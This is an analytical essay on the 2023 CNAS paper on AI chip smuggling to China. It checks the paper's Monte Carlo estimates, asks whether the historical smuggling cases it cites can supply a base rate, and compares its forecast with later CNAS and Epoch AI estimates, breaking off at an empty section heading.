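# Historical Smuggling Cases as Evidence in "Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China"

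## What did the 2023 paper estimate, and how did it reach its numbers?

AI chips are the processors that companies use in data centres to train and run artificial intelligence models. Nvidia, an American company, designs the leading ones, including the A100 (2020) and the H100 (2022). Buyers usually receive the chips inside servers, and a typical H100 server holds eight. Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to export the most powerful AI chips to China, but smugglers have brought some in.

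In October 2023 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, published *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China*, a working paper by Tim Fist and Erich Grunewald on how large this smuggling might become and how the US government could limit it. The paper is short and builds on a longer report, *AI chip smuggling into China* by Grunewald and Aird (2023), which the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a research group, had released twenty days earlier. The longer report sets out the model and its inputs in full.

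Fist and Grunewald use history to argue that governments should expect AI chip smuggling. They write that it "should not come as a surprise" because China has long diverted American technology to forbidden users. The estimates of how many chips smugglers would move come from a simulation of two smuggling routes, not from history, and most of the simulation's inputs were Grunewald and Aird's own judgements.

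### The controls and the way around them

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Department of Commerce that administers and enforces export controls, based the October 2022 rules on two thresholds, one for computing speed and one for interconnect, the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips. The A100 and H100 met both. Nvidia then made the A800 and H800, legal versions with slower interconnect, for Chinese buyers. In October 2023, between the IAPS report and the CNAS paper, the Commerce Department tightened the rules and extended them to more chips, including the A800 and H800. According to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), the change increased the incentive to smuggle.

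The default since 2022 has been to refuse licences, according to C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026), though policy has changed slightly. In December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a successor to the H100, according to The Wire China's *Chasing the Chip Smugglers* (2026).

BIS had few people to enforce all this. Grunewald and Aird put its export enforcement staff at about 240, who covered all controlled goods, with nine export control officers stationed abroad. The officer in Singapore also covered Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines, Thailand and Vietnam. In 2021 these officers made about 1,000 end-use checks, which are visits or inquiries to confirm who has an exported item and how they use it.

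Southeast Asia matters because a smuggler does not have to ship anything from the United States to China. In 2023 Nvidia could sell controlled chips to a buyer in Malaysia or Vietnam without a licence. The buyer could then re-export them (ship them from one foreign country to another) under a false customs label. By sending them to China, the buyer would have broken US law, but Nvidia would not have. CSIS's *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance* divides the process into four stages: buying the chips, evading customs controls, getting the goods out of port, and transshipment. C4ADS (2026) identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million in total, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025.

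Grunewald and Aird compared possible transit countries on their demand for AI chips, rule of law, political alignment, trade volumes and use of Chinese languages. The ten places they judged most likely were Taiwan, India, the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and six Southeast Asian countries (Singapore, Malaysia, Vietnam, Thailand, Indonesia and the Philippines). They thought buying the chips would be harder than moving them, because so few companies make them. An eight-chip H100 server weighs 123 kilograms, and by their figures one Airbus A380 could carry about 550 servers, or 4,400 chips.

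### What the model assumes

Grunewald and Aird forecast how many chips "China-linked actors" could smuggle in 2025 if they made a concerted, large-scale effort. The phrase covers people with connections to the Chinese government, military or intelligence services, including people whose activity the state only tacitly endorses. They also assumed that BIS would keep roughly the resources it had in 2023 and that nobody would introduce new measures aimed at AI chip smuggling.

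Grunewald and Aird chose 2025 because smuggling networks take time to build, and because Nvidia's chips were so scarce in 2023 that even a well-run network might have found few to buy. They also expected the main incentive to smuggle to come with Nvidia's next generation, since the A800 and H800 were still fairly close to the chips they replaced.

They acknowledge that all these choices push the figure above their unconditional best guess about the future. They say they assumed no new countermeasures because the forecast is meant to inform a decision about countermeasures. If it already allowed for possible government action, a low number would look like a reason not to act.

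Grunewald and Aird defined "large scale" smuggling as more than 25,000 chips a year. By one estimate, OpenAI used about that many A100s to train GPT-4, and they thought such a supply could sustain at least one Chinese AI lab for about five years. They counted chips as smuggled only if they physically entered China, which excludes those that Chinese companies legally used in data centres abroad. The two routes they modelled also exclude smugglers who buy chips in the United States and ship them directly to China, and smuggling chains that pass through several countries, although the overall estimate makes some rough allowance for these chains.

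### Two simulated routes

In the first route, smugglers register shell companies in several countries. Each one poses as an AI start-up, a biotech company or a trading firm and orders a small number of chips from a local distributor, so no single distributor or country receives an unusual volume of orders. If one shell company attracts suspicion, the smugglers register another. They relabel the chips as uncontrolled goods and send them to China, most likely by air.

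The second route uses front companies, in this case small cloud-computing providers that do some real business to hide an illicit purpose. Each rents space in a data centre and orders in bulk from Nvidia or from a manufacturer that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. It keeps some of the chips for paying customers and ships the rest to China. An inspector will find working chips and real customers. A front takes more money and planning than a shell company, and the smugglers lose more if BIS uncovers it, but it can buy far more chips.

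For each route, Grunewald and Aird estimated a range for every uncertain quantity and combined the ranges by Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws a random value from each range, multiplies the values together, and repeats this many times. The median is the middle result, and the 95% interval contains the central 95 percent of results. This interval reflects how confident the researchers are, given their assumptions, rather than how much past smuggling has varied.

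| Route | Input | Central value | 95% interval | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shell companies | Nvidia distributors in the ten places | 21 | fixed | Count from Nvidia's website |
| Shell companies | Chance that a distributor sells to a shell company | 60% | fixed | Conjecture about how closely distributors vet small buyers |
| Shell companies | Growth in the number of distributors by 2025 | 1.7 times | 1 to 3 | Recent rise in demand for Nvidia's chips |
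| Shell companies | Shell companies buying from each distributor | 3 | 0.3 to 35 | Conjecture |
| Shell companies | Chips per shell company per year | 100 | 10 to 1,000 | Impression, which interviews supported, that distributors hold little stock |
| Cloud fronts | Fronts in operation | 2 | 0.4 to 14 | Judgement that more than about ten would attract scrutiny |
| Cloud fronts | Chips per front per year | 8,000 | 1,000 to 60,000 | Comparison with known orders by legitimate companies |
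| Cloud fronts | Share of chips sent to China | 80% | 40% to 99% | Judgement about what suppliers and customers would notice |
| Both | Share of chips lost on the way | 2% | 0.1% to 12% | Rule of thumb on shipping inspections, adjusted by judgement |

The cloud-front estimate is easy to check by hand. Two fronts that each buy 8,000 chips, divert 80 percent of them and lose 2 percent in transit would deliver

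2 × 8,000 × 0.80 × 0.98 ≈ 12,500 chips a year.

Grunewald and Aird give a median of 14,000 and an interval of 900 to 210,000. Their model multiplies its inputs, so the natural midpoint of a range is the same factor from both ends, about 2.4 for the range of 0.4 to 14 fronts. Fitting a log-normal distribution (a bell curve on a multiplicative scale) to the stated intervals and rerunning the calculation gives a median of about 14,400 and an interval of about 950 to 216,000. Rounding can explain the small difference from the published result.

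The shell-company estimate does not reproduce in the same way. Its central values give

21 × 0.60 × 1.7 × 3 × 100 × 0.98 ≈ 6,300 chips a year,

but the published median is 1,500, with an interval of 10 to 190,000. Fitted log-normal distributions give a median of about 6,900 and an interval of 240 to 199,000. The upper ends nearly agree, while the lower ends are a factor of 24 apart, so the simulation seems to have produced many more very small outcomes than the written inputs imply. Grunewald and Aird offer no reason for this. Their appendix on code consists of a link to an online notebook, without commentary, and their account of the route contains nothing that would cut the median to a quarter of its expected size.

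The gap affects the conclusions somewhat. Grunewald and Aird put the chance that the shell-company route would deliver more than 25,000 chips at 13 percent, but the inputs as written imply about 23 percent. For the cloud fronts they give 33 percent, which is consistent with the inputs.

Grunewald and Aird also estimated how much smuggling would add to the price of a chip, by guessing at salaries, office rents, data-centre fees and freight. Shell companies would add about $4,700 per chip, or 47 percent of the usual price of an A100 but only 14 percent of the price of the more expensive H100. Cloud fronts would add about $580, because they spread their costs over so many chips. These figures assume that smugglers sell at cost, and Grunewald and Aird say they rest mostly on intuition. If the figures are roughly right, the added expense would do little to discourage smuggling.

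### How much of the model rests on experience

Only one input, the share of chips lost in transit, draws on the general record of illicit trade. Grunewald and Aird started from a rule of thumb that inspectors open about one shipping container in ten, then lowered the loss to 2 percent because customs officers would seldom recognise a controlled chip. The rule concerns sea freight, but they expected the chips to travel mostly by air. The input also has little effect on the results, since raising the loss from 2 to 10 percent would lower either estimate by only about 8 percent.

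Interviews influenced the smuggling routes more than the numerical estimates. An export enforcement expert told Grunewald and Aird that the cloud-front scheme sounded feasible and could go unnoticed for years. A former employee of an AI chip company and a person who had helped to place a large order both confirmed that distributors keep few chips in stock, which supports the idea that shell companies would have to buy in small lots. These interviews do not establish how many shell companies or fronts smugglers would manage to run.

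In the shell-company route, the quantities that matter most are the number of shells per distributor and the number of chips per shell. Each spans a factor of 100 or more, and together they account for nearly all the spread that the written inputs produce. For the cloud fronts, the quantities that matter most are the number of fronts and the size of their orders. Order size could at least be compared with legitimate purchases. Amazon offered clusters of about 4,000 A100s to any customer with minimal vetting, and ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, had ordered around 100,000 chips, so an order for 8,000 would not look strange. But these examples show what a legitimate company could buy, and are weak evidence of what a smuggler could buy undetected. Grunewald and Aird say that the secrecy of the trade left them relying in part on "abstract reasoning and conjecture".

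### The combined estimate

Grunewald and Aird concluded that a concerted effort could bring 5,500 chips into China in 2025, with a 95% interval of 150 to 200,000 and about a 20% chance of more than 25,000. They expected the number to rise gradually in later years. They reached this headline figure by applying further judgement to the results of their simulations. The median of 5,500 is the geometric mean of the interval's endpoints, and a log-normal distribution with that interval implies the 20% chance.

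In setting the interval, Grunewald and Aird considered that smugglers might use both routes at once, or a better route than either, and that companies other than Nvidia might soon make chips worth smuggling. But they also regarded both routes as optimistic from China's point of view, and had a general sense that smuggling chips in quantity is harder in practice than it looks. That scepticism helps to explain why the combined median is well below the 14,000 estimated for the cloud-front route. The median is still far above the only earlier estimate they knew of, a rough figure of about 50 A100s a year by a researcher named Pollack.

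The median can also mislead because the distribution is so lopsided. A small chance of a very large operation raises the mean to nearly 30,000 chips, more than five times the median. Someone estimating the expected loss to the export controls would therefore use a much higher number than someone looking for the most likely order of magnitude.

CNAS stated the result more loosely. Fist and Grunewald wrote that smugglers could move thousands to tens of thousands of chips a year if they tried, with simulated outcomes ranging from hundreds to hundreds of thousands. They added that the upper bound would be about 4 percent of the AI chips produced worldwide in 2025. The 4 percent appears to come from the IAPS report, where the denominator is a guess that Nvidia would make five million of its leading chips that year.

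Both documents give a much smaller number for 2023 itself, based on a guess rather than the simulation. Grunewald and Aird guessed that smugglers would bring in hundreds of controlled chips that year, with an interval of 25 to 5,000. They had little evidence beyond Reuters interviews with vendors in Hong Kong and mainland China who could supply small numbers of A100s, and a video on Chinese social media that showed someone with four H100s. Their main reason for a low figure was that Chinese companies could still buy the A800 and H800 legally. They thought smuggling of the A100 and H100 would almost disappear if enough of those chips were on the market. The rules of October 2023 removed that reason within weeks. The CNAS paper kept the guess of hundreds but called the low thousands plausible, and described the existing trade as the work of independent entrepreneurs more than of state-backed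 networks.

Fist and Grunewald asked readers to treat the estimates mainly as a sign that large-scale smuggling was at least plausible. That is a fair reading of their model, because the top of the combined interval is more than 1,000 times the bottom, and very few outcomes would have proved it wrong. It is also unclear which number should count as the forecast. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, Grunewald and Fist (2025) described the October 2023 paper as giving even odds that smugglers making a concerted effort would move over 12,500 chips in 2024. That figure is more than double the IAPS median and applies to a year earlier.

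## Can the past smuggling cases it cites give a base rate?

Most of the simulation's inputs were judgements, so past smuggling would be an obvious check on them. A forecaster could take a set of comparable cases, called a reference class, work out how often smugglers succeeded or what share of the goods they diverted, and use that base rate as a starting estimate for AI chips. Calculating a base rate requires a denominator. If a network moved $65 million of goods, the forecaster also needs to know how much smugglers tried to move, or how much there was to divert.

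The cases in the CNAS paper and in Grunewald and Aird's longer report do not provide a base rate. Several include dollar values, but none includes a denominator. Converted into chips, the values range from about 300 a year to 19 million. The cases are much better evidence that large-scale smuggling is feasible.

### What the two documents cite

Fist and Grunewald support their claim about China's long record of diversion with Hugo Meijer's *Trading with the Enemy* (2016), a history of US export control policy towards China, and *Silicon Twist* (2022), a study by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) of Chinese military purchasing. They add that traders in Hong Kong and mainland China sold about $570 million of US chips to Russia in 2022. They also cite the nuclear programmes of Iran and North Korea, which relied on smuggled dual-use goods (goods with both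 civilian and military uses), as a "direct analogy" for what a state may do when it badly wants a technology.

Grunewald and Aird also use the Russian and nuclear examples. They add a network that shipped more than $65 million of chips from the United States to Russia between 2008 and 2014, the trade in caesium-137 and uranium around the Black Sea, and the worldwide trades in drugs and small arms. Their list appears after the quantity estimates, in a section on whether China-linked actors would attempt large-scale smuggling.

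### What the figures count

The $570 million figure is third-hand. Fist and Grunewald took it from the Carnegie Endowment's *Hong Kong's Technology Lifeline to Russia* (2023), by Brian Kot, who took it from the newspaper Nikkei Asia. Nikkei had searched Russian customs records from 24 February to 31 December 2022 for chip transactions worth at least $100,000 each. According to eeNews Europe's *Chinese firms breaking Russian embargo with US chips*, Nikkei found 3,292, worth more than $1 billion in total, and about 70 percent were for chips labelled as American chipmakers' products. Hong Kong and mainland China accounted for 1,774 of the transactions in American-labelled chips, worth $570 million, up from 230 worth $51 million in the same months of 2021.

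The $570 million therefore covers ten months, omits small deals, and includes every large sale of American-labelled chips, whether or not it broke the law. Kot writes that many of the Hong Kong sales did. The figure also counts only chips that arrived, and nobody recorded how many orders from Russian buyers failed.

Other counts of the Russian trade give quite different totals, largely because they cover different goods and periods. The Moscow Times (2022) cited a Reuters finding of at least $2.6 billion in computer components and electronics between April and October 2022, of which at least $777 million came from US companies. The New York Times later examined nearly 800,000 shipments from 2022 to 2024 and found almost $4 billion of restricted chips from more than 6,000 companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *$4 billion in restricted US chips flowed to Russia*.

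The $65 million comes from a single prosecution. *How military technology reaches Russia in breach of U.S. export controls* (Gauthier-Villars, Stecklow and Shiffman, 2022), a Reuters investigation, describes how Alexander Brazhnikov Jr. bought microelectronics inside the United States, relabelled them, and sent them to Moscow apartments and vacant storefronts linked to his father. The 1,923 shipments averaged about $34,000 each, roughly the price of one H100. The scheme used 50 foreign shell companies to launder the payments, whereas the shell companies in Grunewald and Aird's model place the orders. The Brazhnikovs also shipped directly from the United States, a route the model leaves out.

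Prosecutions are a poor sample for estimating a base rate. They exclude the networks that nobody caught, and probably also those that failed too early to interest a prosecutor.

The remaining cases have the same difficulty. *Silicon Twist* counts chips in Chinese military contracts. ASCF's *Chinese Military Using US Semiconductors to Train Combat AI* gives the total as 97 AI chips, of which only one came from a Chinese company, and that one was a clone of an American design. CSET calls this a "limited view" of the military's access. The arrests around the Black Sea count only smugglers who failed. *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* cites two programmes that smuggling helped to build, in Iran and North Korea, but mentions none that stalled for lack of parts. Its drug and arms figures are estimates of entire world markets. A forecaster cannot average these successes, failures and market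 sizes into one rate.

### How closely the cases resemble AI chip smuggling

The most obvious difference in the Russian case is that chips passed through China and Hong Kong to buyers in Russia, whereas AI chips are smuggled into China. Hong Kong imported $162 billion of integrated circuits in 2020, according to the Carnegie Endowment, so traders there could buy ordinary chips in a huge open market. Their government also refused to enforce American sanctions. An AI chip smuggler first has to get controlled chips from a wary seller, and then get them out of a third country whose government may or may not care.

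That government's attitude can matter a great deal. Kot compares two other transshipment hubs. Microchip exports from the United Arab Emirates to Russia rose from $1.6 million in 2021 to $24.3 million in 2022, while Singapore, which had joined the sanctions, cut its semiconductor exports to Russia to almost nothing. Both are on Grunewald and Aird's list of ten likely transit countries for AI chips. A diversion rate based on Hong Kong's chip exports to Russia would have been badly wrong for Singapore's.

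The military contracts in *Silicon Twist* involved diverting chips from one user to another within China, not smuggling them across a border, as Grunewald and Aird concede in a footnote. Before October 2022, the controls on these chips targeted particular users and uses, so a supplier could import them into China legally and then pass them to a military unit. This was much easier than what a smuggler has to do under the current controls.

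"Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China" also concedes a difference in suppliers. Only one or a few companies make leading AI chips, and Nvidia decides which customers receive large orders. Many companies make the ordinary chips that Russia buys, and nuclear goods also have more suppliers and a more dispersed supply chain than AI chips do. AI chips ought therefore to be harder to obtain than the goods in any of the precedents.

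Chips are, however, harder to detect in transit than drugs or radioactive material. Sensors can pick up radioactive material, which can also injure whoever carries it, and drugs have a scent and are usually easy to recognise, though Grunewald and Aird note that nuclear smuggling also involves tools and equipment that are not radioactive. *Silicon Twist*, as quoted in Defense One (2022), says that chips "in transit do not carry an easily observable signature". AI chips are therefore probably harder to buy than drugs or uranium but easier to move. The cited cases don't show how much weight to give each difference, so it is unclear whether a historical rate should be raised or lowered for AI chips.

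State backing is the strongest point in favour of the nuclear analogy. Grunewald and Aird argue that nuclear technology and AI chips may both matter enough to national security for a state to actively support smuggling. This fits the concerted effort they modelled but fits the 2023 trade less well, since Fist and Grunewald thought independent entrepreneurs were behind most of it.

A closer parallel came too late for either document to cite. According to Nover's *Middlemen help US chips into China and Russia*, a pharmaceutical company in Mumbai reportedly sold more than 1,000 Dell servers containing H100s to Russian companies between April and August 2024. If each server held the usual eight chips, one company in a third country moved over 8,000 H100s in five months, about equal to the model's expected annual purchases by a cloud front. The case involves the right product and supplier, but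 it is a single success with no count of how many attempts were made.

### From dollars to chips

In a footnote, Grunewald and Aird convert the drug and arms trades into H100s at $35,000 each. The same sum for the two Russian cases gives

$65 million ÷ $35,000 ≈ 1,860 chips, or about 300 a year over six years,

$570 million ÷ $35,000 ≈ 16,300 chips in 2022.

| Precedent | Who cites it | What the source measures | H100s a year at $35,000 each |
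|---|---|---|---|
| Diversion to China's military | CNAS; Grunewald and Aird | 97 AI chips in military contracts | No dollar value |
| Nuclear programmes of Iran and North Korea | CNAS; Grunewald and Aird | Two examples | No dollar value |
| Black Sea radioactive material | Grunewald and Aird | Arrests | No dollar value |
| Network supplying Russia, 2008–2014 | Grunewald and Aird | More than $65 million in total | About 300 |
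| US chips to Russia via China and Hong Kong, 2022 | CNAS; Grunewald and Aird | About $570 million | About 16,000 |
| Small arms and light weapons, worldwide | Grunewald and Aird | $1.7 billion to $3.5 billion a year | 50,000 to 100,000 |
| Drugs, worldwide | Grunewald and Aird | $426 billion to $652 billion a year | 12 million to 19 million |

Any base rate drawn from these cases depends almost entirely on the choice of reference class. The 2008–2014 network falls far short of the 25,000 chips a year that Grunewald and Aird call large-scale smuggling, the Russian trade of 2022 comes fairly close, and the arms trade easily exceeds it. The drug trade is no guide because it corresponds to at least twice as many chips as Grunewald and Aird guessed Nvidia would make in 2025.

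Even within one case, the estimated number of chips depends heavily on the assumed price. At $10,000 each, the paper's price for an A100, the Russian trade would amount to 57,000 chips, well above the threshold. But the actual goods were mostly far cheaper. One Hong Kong trader in the Nikkei data, Agu Information Technology, sold more than 60,000 Intel chips for $18.7 million, or about $310 each. Nikkei later looked at Japanese chips, and the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Japan-made semiconductors skirt sanctions to enter Russia through third countries* reports at least 2 million units worth about $11 million, or about $5.50 each.

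A deeper problem with dividing by price is that it assumes smugglers who can move a given sum in cheap chips could move the same sum in expensive ones. The main obstacle to smuggling AI chips is buying them unnoticed, not paying for them, and a dollar total from the Russian trade is little help in estimating how hard that is.

One could try to estimate the missing denominator from Kot's figures. Kot says Hong Kong imported $162 billion of integrated circuits, 24.3 percent of world trade in them, which implies a world total of about $670 billion. The $570 million is about 0.09 percent of that total. The same share of five million Nvidia chips would be about 4,300, not far from Grunewald and Aird's median of 5,500.

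Dividing by Russian demand is equally reasonable and gives a very different result. *How (and How Many) Western Chips are Getting to Russia?* puts Russia's usual pre-war imports in four important chip categories at $80 million to $100 million a month. Nikkei's total of over $1 billion in ten months is about the same rate. By Grunewald and Aird's reading, China's largest internet companies had ordered about 500,000 A800s for 2023 and 2024, so smugglers would need to bring in hundreds of thousands of chips to meet Chinese demand as fully.

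Neither comparison is rigorous. The product categories do not match, and in Reuters' *The supply chain that keeps tech flowing to Russia* (2022), a US Commerce Department spokesperson said that Russia's access to semiconductors had fallen by nearly 70 percent. But the contrast shows why a share of world trade would mislead. Russia takes a tiny part of the world's chips because it is a small customer, while China would be one of the largest customers for AI chips if it could buy them freely.

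### Pollack's estimate

The nearest thing to a base-rate calculation is Pollack's median estimate of 50 A100s smuggled to China a year, which Grunewald and Aird took from an unpublished manuscript of April 2023. Pollack multiplied Nvidia's annual production of A100s, estimated at about 1.5 million, by the percentage that smugglers might divert to China. The 95% interval ran from 0 to 40,000 chips. The median is therefore about one in 30,000 of the A100s produced, and the upper bound is 2.7 percent.

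This method does have a denominator, but it lacks an observed diversion rate. Grunewald and Aird mention no historical record behind the percentage, and an interval of zero to 2.7 percent suggests that Pollack had little evidence to go on. The calculation has the form of a base rate, but it uses a judgement in place of a historical frequency.

Grunewald and Aird thought the estimate was too low, because the Reuters interviews with vendors had since ruled out zero. They kept the upper bound of 40,000 chips, raised the lower bound to 10, and gave a new median of 2,000, with a 4 percent chance of more than 25,000. A log-normal distribution with that interval does give 4 percent, but its median is about 630. They do not explain why their median is higher.

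The revision shows that the method is sensitive at the low end. A few news reports of small sales moved the median by a factor of at least 12 but barely changed the roughly 3 percent chance of large-scale smuggling. That chance is still far below the 20 percent in Grunewald and Aird's forecast. They attribute part of the difference in quantities to Pollack considering only A100s. Another part must come from their forecast being conditional on a concerted effort, whereas Pollack estimated what would happen in a given year.

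### What the precedents can support

The best defence of the historical cases is that Fist and Grunewald wanted to show that large-scale smuggling was plausible, and a few clear successes are enough to show that without a base rate. The cases also contain useful information about smuggling methods, some of which bears directly on the model's assumptions.

One such assumption is that smugglers can replace a shell company as soon as it attracts suspicion. The Russian trade supports this well. Agu Information Technology was set up in April 2022, after the invasion of Ukraine, and was shipping Intel chips to Russia by September. Re: Russia (2023) notes that many of the other traders were also small and new. A manager at a US semiconductor distributor told Nikkei that Hong Kong traders who are caught can change their name or use another company. The pattern has lasted. ICIJ's *Hong Kong firms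 feed European tech to Russia's war in Ukraine* (2026) covers a recent report in which the Committee for Freedom in Hong Kong Foundation calls the city a "systemic hub" for sanctioned goods.

The precedents also provide evidence about enforcement. Gauthier-Villars and colleagues describe a Texas company that sold radiation-hardened memory chips, which can survive in missiles and satellites, to a firm in Bulgaria. More than 100 of the chips reached Moscow in May 2015, according to Russian customs records and US prosecutors. The company's founder went to the FBI in early 2016, but a US export control officer did not visit Sofia until December 2018, when a representative of the Bulgarian firm said the chips were still in Bulgaria. Indictments followed in 2020. The accused deny wrongdoing and remain out of reach of US courts. The case resembles what Grunewald and Aird feared for AI chips, in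 which a plausible customer in a friendly third country buys the chips, and the check comes years late and relies on the suspect's word.

The record of end-use checks in China was poor even for legally imported goods. Grunewald and Aird quote Meijer's account of the early 2000s, when the Chinese government limited the number of American end-use visits each year and often warned the companies in advance. In 2004 the two governments agreed that China's Ministry of Commerce would schedule each visit within 60 days of a request, but officials completed only 35 percent of the visits on time between 2005 and 2007.

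That 35 percent is the only true rate in this material, but it measures whether inspections happened on time, and a late inspection can still find the goods. American officials also would not ordinarily visit the buyer of a smuggled chip, because nobody has declared that buyer to them. The figure is still a reason to doubt that the United States could find chips once they had entered China, and therefore to concentrate on sellers and transit countries.

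### Why the Russian trade was easier to measure

Researchers could estimate the value of Russia's imports because Russian importers declared them. Importing an American chip broke American law but not Russian law, so customs entries often named the manufacturer. Commercial data companies sold these entries to journalists. Nikkei bought its records from Export Genius, an Indian firm.

Russian weapons captured in the war provided a second source of evidence. The Royal United Services Institute, a British defence research group, examined some of them in 2022 and found that most of their microchips came from the United States, East Asia and Western Europe. Reuters photographed a Texas Instruments chip on a circuit board from a Russian cruise missile. According to StateWatch's *At Least $200M Worth of Microchips, Military and Dual-Use Equipment Reached Russia*, the report that ICIJ covered matched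 customs data and company registries with components that Ukrainian soldiers had recovered.

Even in Russia, customs records have become less reliable. TechSpot reports that official imports of Intel and AMD processors fell from 537,000 in 2023 to 37,000 in 2024, while chips kept arriving through unofficial channels. Someone relying only on the official figures would wrongly conclude that the sanctions had worked.

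Researchers lack comparable trade records or battlefield recoveries for AI chips in China. Smugglers mislabel the chips, so trade records show only accurately described shipments. The chips then go into data centres, where opposing armies will not recover them. Public procurement contracts help a little. C4ADS found at least 56 restricted chips, worth about $1.7 million, in contracts of Chinese universities and research institutions between July 2025 and January 2026, and the Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (2026) found military requests for American chips. These contracts give only a minimum, and they leave out private companies, which are the largest users of AI chips and do not have to publish their purchases.

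A chip found in China was not necessarily smuggled. Grunewald and Aird cite two estimates of the number of A100s in the country in May 2023: 40,000 to 50,000 and 200,000. Most of those chips had entered legally before October 2022. An H100 was better evidence of smuggling, because Nvidia had never been allowed to sell that model there.

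## How many chips does later evidence suggest were smuggled?

In June 2025 Grunewald and Fist estimated that smugglers had brought about 140,000 AI chips into China in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. The research group Epoch AI later estimated that the equivalent of 660,000 H100s had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Both estimates are far above the 2023 forecast, but they rely on guesses about trade that nobody has observed, and prosecutors have traced far fewer chips to China.

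### The 2025 CNAS estimate

In 2023, reporters had found people selling tens of chips at a time. By 2025 there was much more evidence, and Grunewald and Fist cite investigations by six news outlets. One broker handled an order for 2,400 H100s worth $120 million, and another handled a deal worth $103 million. The founder of a Chinese start-up guessed that China held more than 100,000 H100s.

They also searched three Chinese websites (Baidu Tieba, JD.com and Taobao) and found 132 listings for controlled chips, 57 for servers and 75 for single cards. Some sellers on Baidu Tieba stated their stock, which averaged about 1,200 chips for server listings and 400 for card listings. If every listing had the average stock, the total would be

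57 × 1,200 + 75 × 400 ≈ 98,000 chips,

which matches the figure of around 100,000 that they report. It is weak evidence of quantity, because some listings were probably fake and stock on one date is not a year's sales. Grunewald and Fist call the data patchy and use it mainly to show that a market exists.

The estimate of 140,000 comes from another simulation of two routes. For the main route they counted sellers inside China, whereas the 2023 model had counted shell companies abroad. The Wall Street Journal had reported about 70 sellers in July 2024 and verified 25 of them. Grunewald and Fist allowed for roughly half or double that number, 38 to 150 sellers, and assumed that each sold between 17 and 1,000 chips a month. The midpoints of these ranges, on a multiplicative scale, are about 75 sellers and 130 chips:

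75 × 130 × 12 ≈ 117,000 chips a year.

The other route again uses cloud-computing companies as fronts. The midpoints of its ranges give about 63,000 chips a year, but Grunewald and Fist thought there was only a 20 percent chance that this route was operating alongside the first. They put the chance that only the first route was operating at 75 percent, and the chance that the whole framework was wrong at 5 percent.

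The result depends heavily on sales per seller. Grunewald and Fist's own tally of news reports gives an average of about 200 chips per seller a year, or 17 a month, which they use as the bottom of their range. With that average in place of the midpoint, the main route yields

75 × 200 = 15,000 chips a year,

about an eighth as many.

Grunewald and Fist chose higher numbers because they expected a long tail of large sellers. Reporters had found single deals of 2,000, 2,400 and 4,800 chips, and some sellers described monthly orders in the hundreds. The most professional smugglers might also have escaped reporters' notice. Grunewald and Fist acknowledge an opposite bias, since reporters are more likely to hear about large orders than small ones.

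A long tail is plausible, but it would mean a few very large sellers, whereas the model raises the typical seller's sales. If 75 ordinary sellers sold 15,000 chips in total, another eight or nine sellers at the top of the range, each selling 12,000 chips a year, would bring the total to 117,000. Raising the typical seller's sales also explains most of the difference from 2023. The shell-company inputs in the earlier model implied about 64 shell companies buying 100 chips a year each. The new model has a similar number of sellers, but each sells about 16 times as many chips.

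### Epoch AI's two methods

Epoch AI counts chips in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same computing power. This matters for 2025 because smugglers increasingly handled Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips that year, and one of these, the B200, counts as more than two H100s.

Epoch AI's first method counts chips at the point of diversion, when they leave legitimate supply chains. The researchers collected allegations from indictments and news investigations, leaving out attempts that clearly failed. The allegations of diverted or missing chips add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, roughly a quarter of the compute that China had imported legally or produced itself.

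Two cases make up nearly 90 percent of that total. The Super Micro case, in which US prosecutors allege that $2.5 billion of servers went to a pass-through company, accounts for about 141,000. Megaspeed, a cloud provider in Singapore, accounts for about 111,000. It had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors by November 2025, but Nvidia catalogued only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI treats the other 50,000 as possibly diverted. The remaining cases come to about 30,000.

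Epoch AI then discounts these figures for false or overstated allegations. It assumes that between none and all of Megaspeed's missing chips went to China, along with $1.25 billion to $2.5 billion of the Super Micro servers, and takes off about another 20 percent for inaccurate reporting. To allow for smuggling that nobody detected, it divides by a detection rate with a median of about 25 percent. The middle of each range gives

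(106,000 + 55,500 + 30,000) × 0.80 ÷ 0.25 ≈ 613,000 H100-equivalents,

somewhat above the simulation's median of 530,000.

The detection rate is the weakest input. Epoch AI based it partly on detection rates for tax evasion (25 percent) and corporate fraud (33 percent). It argues that chip smuggling should be easier to detect than some other illicit trades, because catching a repeat offender also exposes earlier shipments. Its main text still gives a wide 90 percent interval of 10 to 80 percent, while a note gives 10 to 60 percent. Lowering the rate from 80 percent to 10 percent would multiply the estimated total by eight.

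For the second method, which is based on resale inside China, Epoch AI reuses Grunewald and Fist's ranges for the number of sellers in 2024 and for sales per seller, including the assumed long tail. It widens the range for the number of sellers in 2025 and raises the upper limit on sales for April to July of that year, when the United States had blocked the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for China. It also assumes that about 82 percent of smuggled chips pass through such sellers, and scales up its estimate to cover the rest. The median estimate is about 700,000.

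Epoch AI's resale estimate therefore cannot independently confirm the CNAS estimate. Epoch AI also compares its own estimate with a projection by Aqib Zakaria of ChinaTalk, but that projection is not independent either, because Zakaria started from the CNAS figure for 2024. The diversion estimate is a better check, although it includes a few of the same brokers.

Epoch AI combines its two methods by averaging their random draws, and notes that this raises the median and narrows the interval. The combined lower bound is 290,000, compared with 180,000 for the diversion method alone and 230,000 for the resale method alone. The narrower interval is justified only if the errors in the two methods are largely unrelated.

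### What prosecutors have alleged

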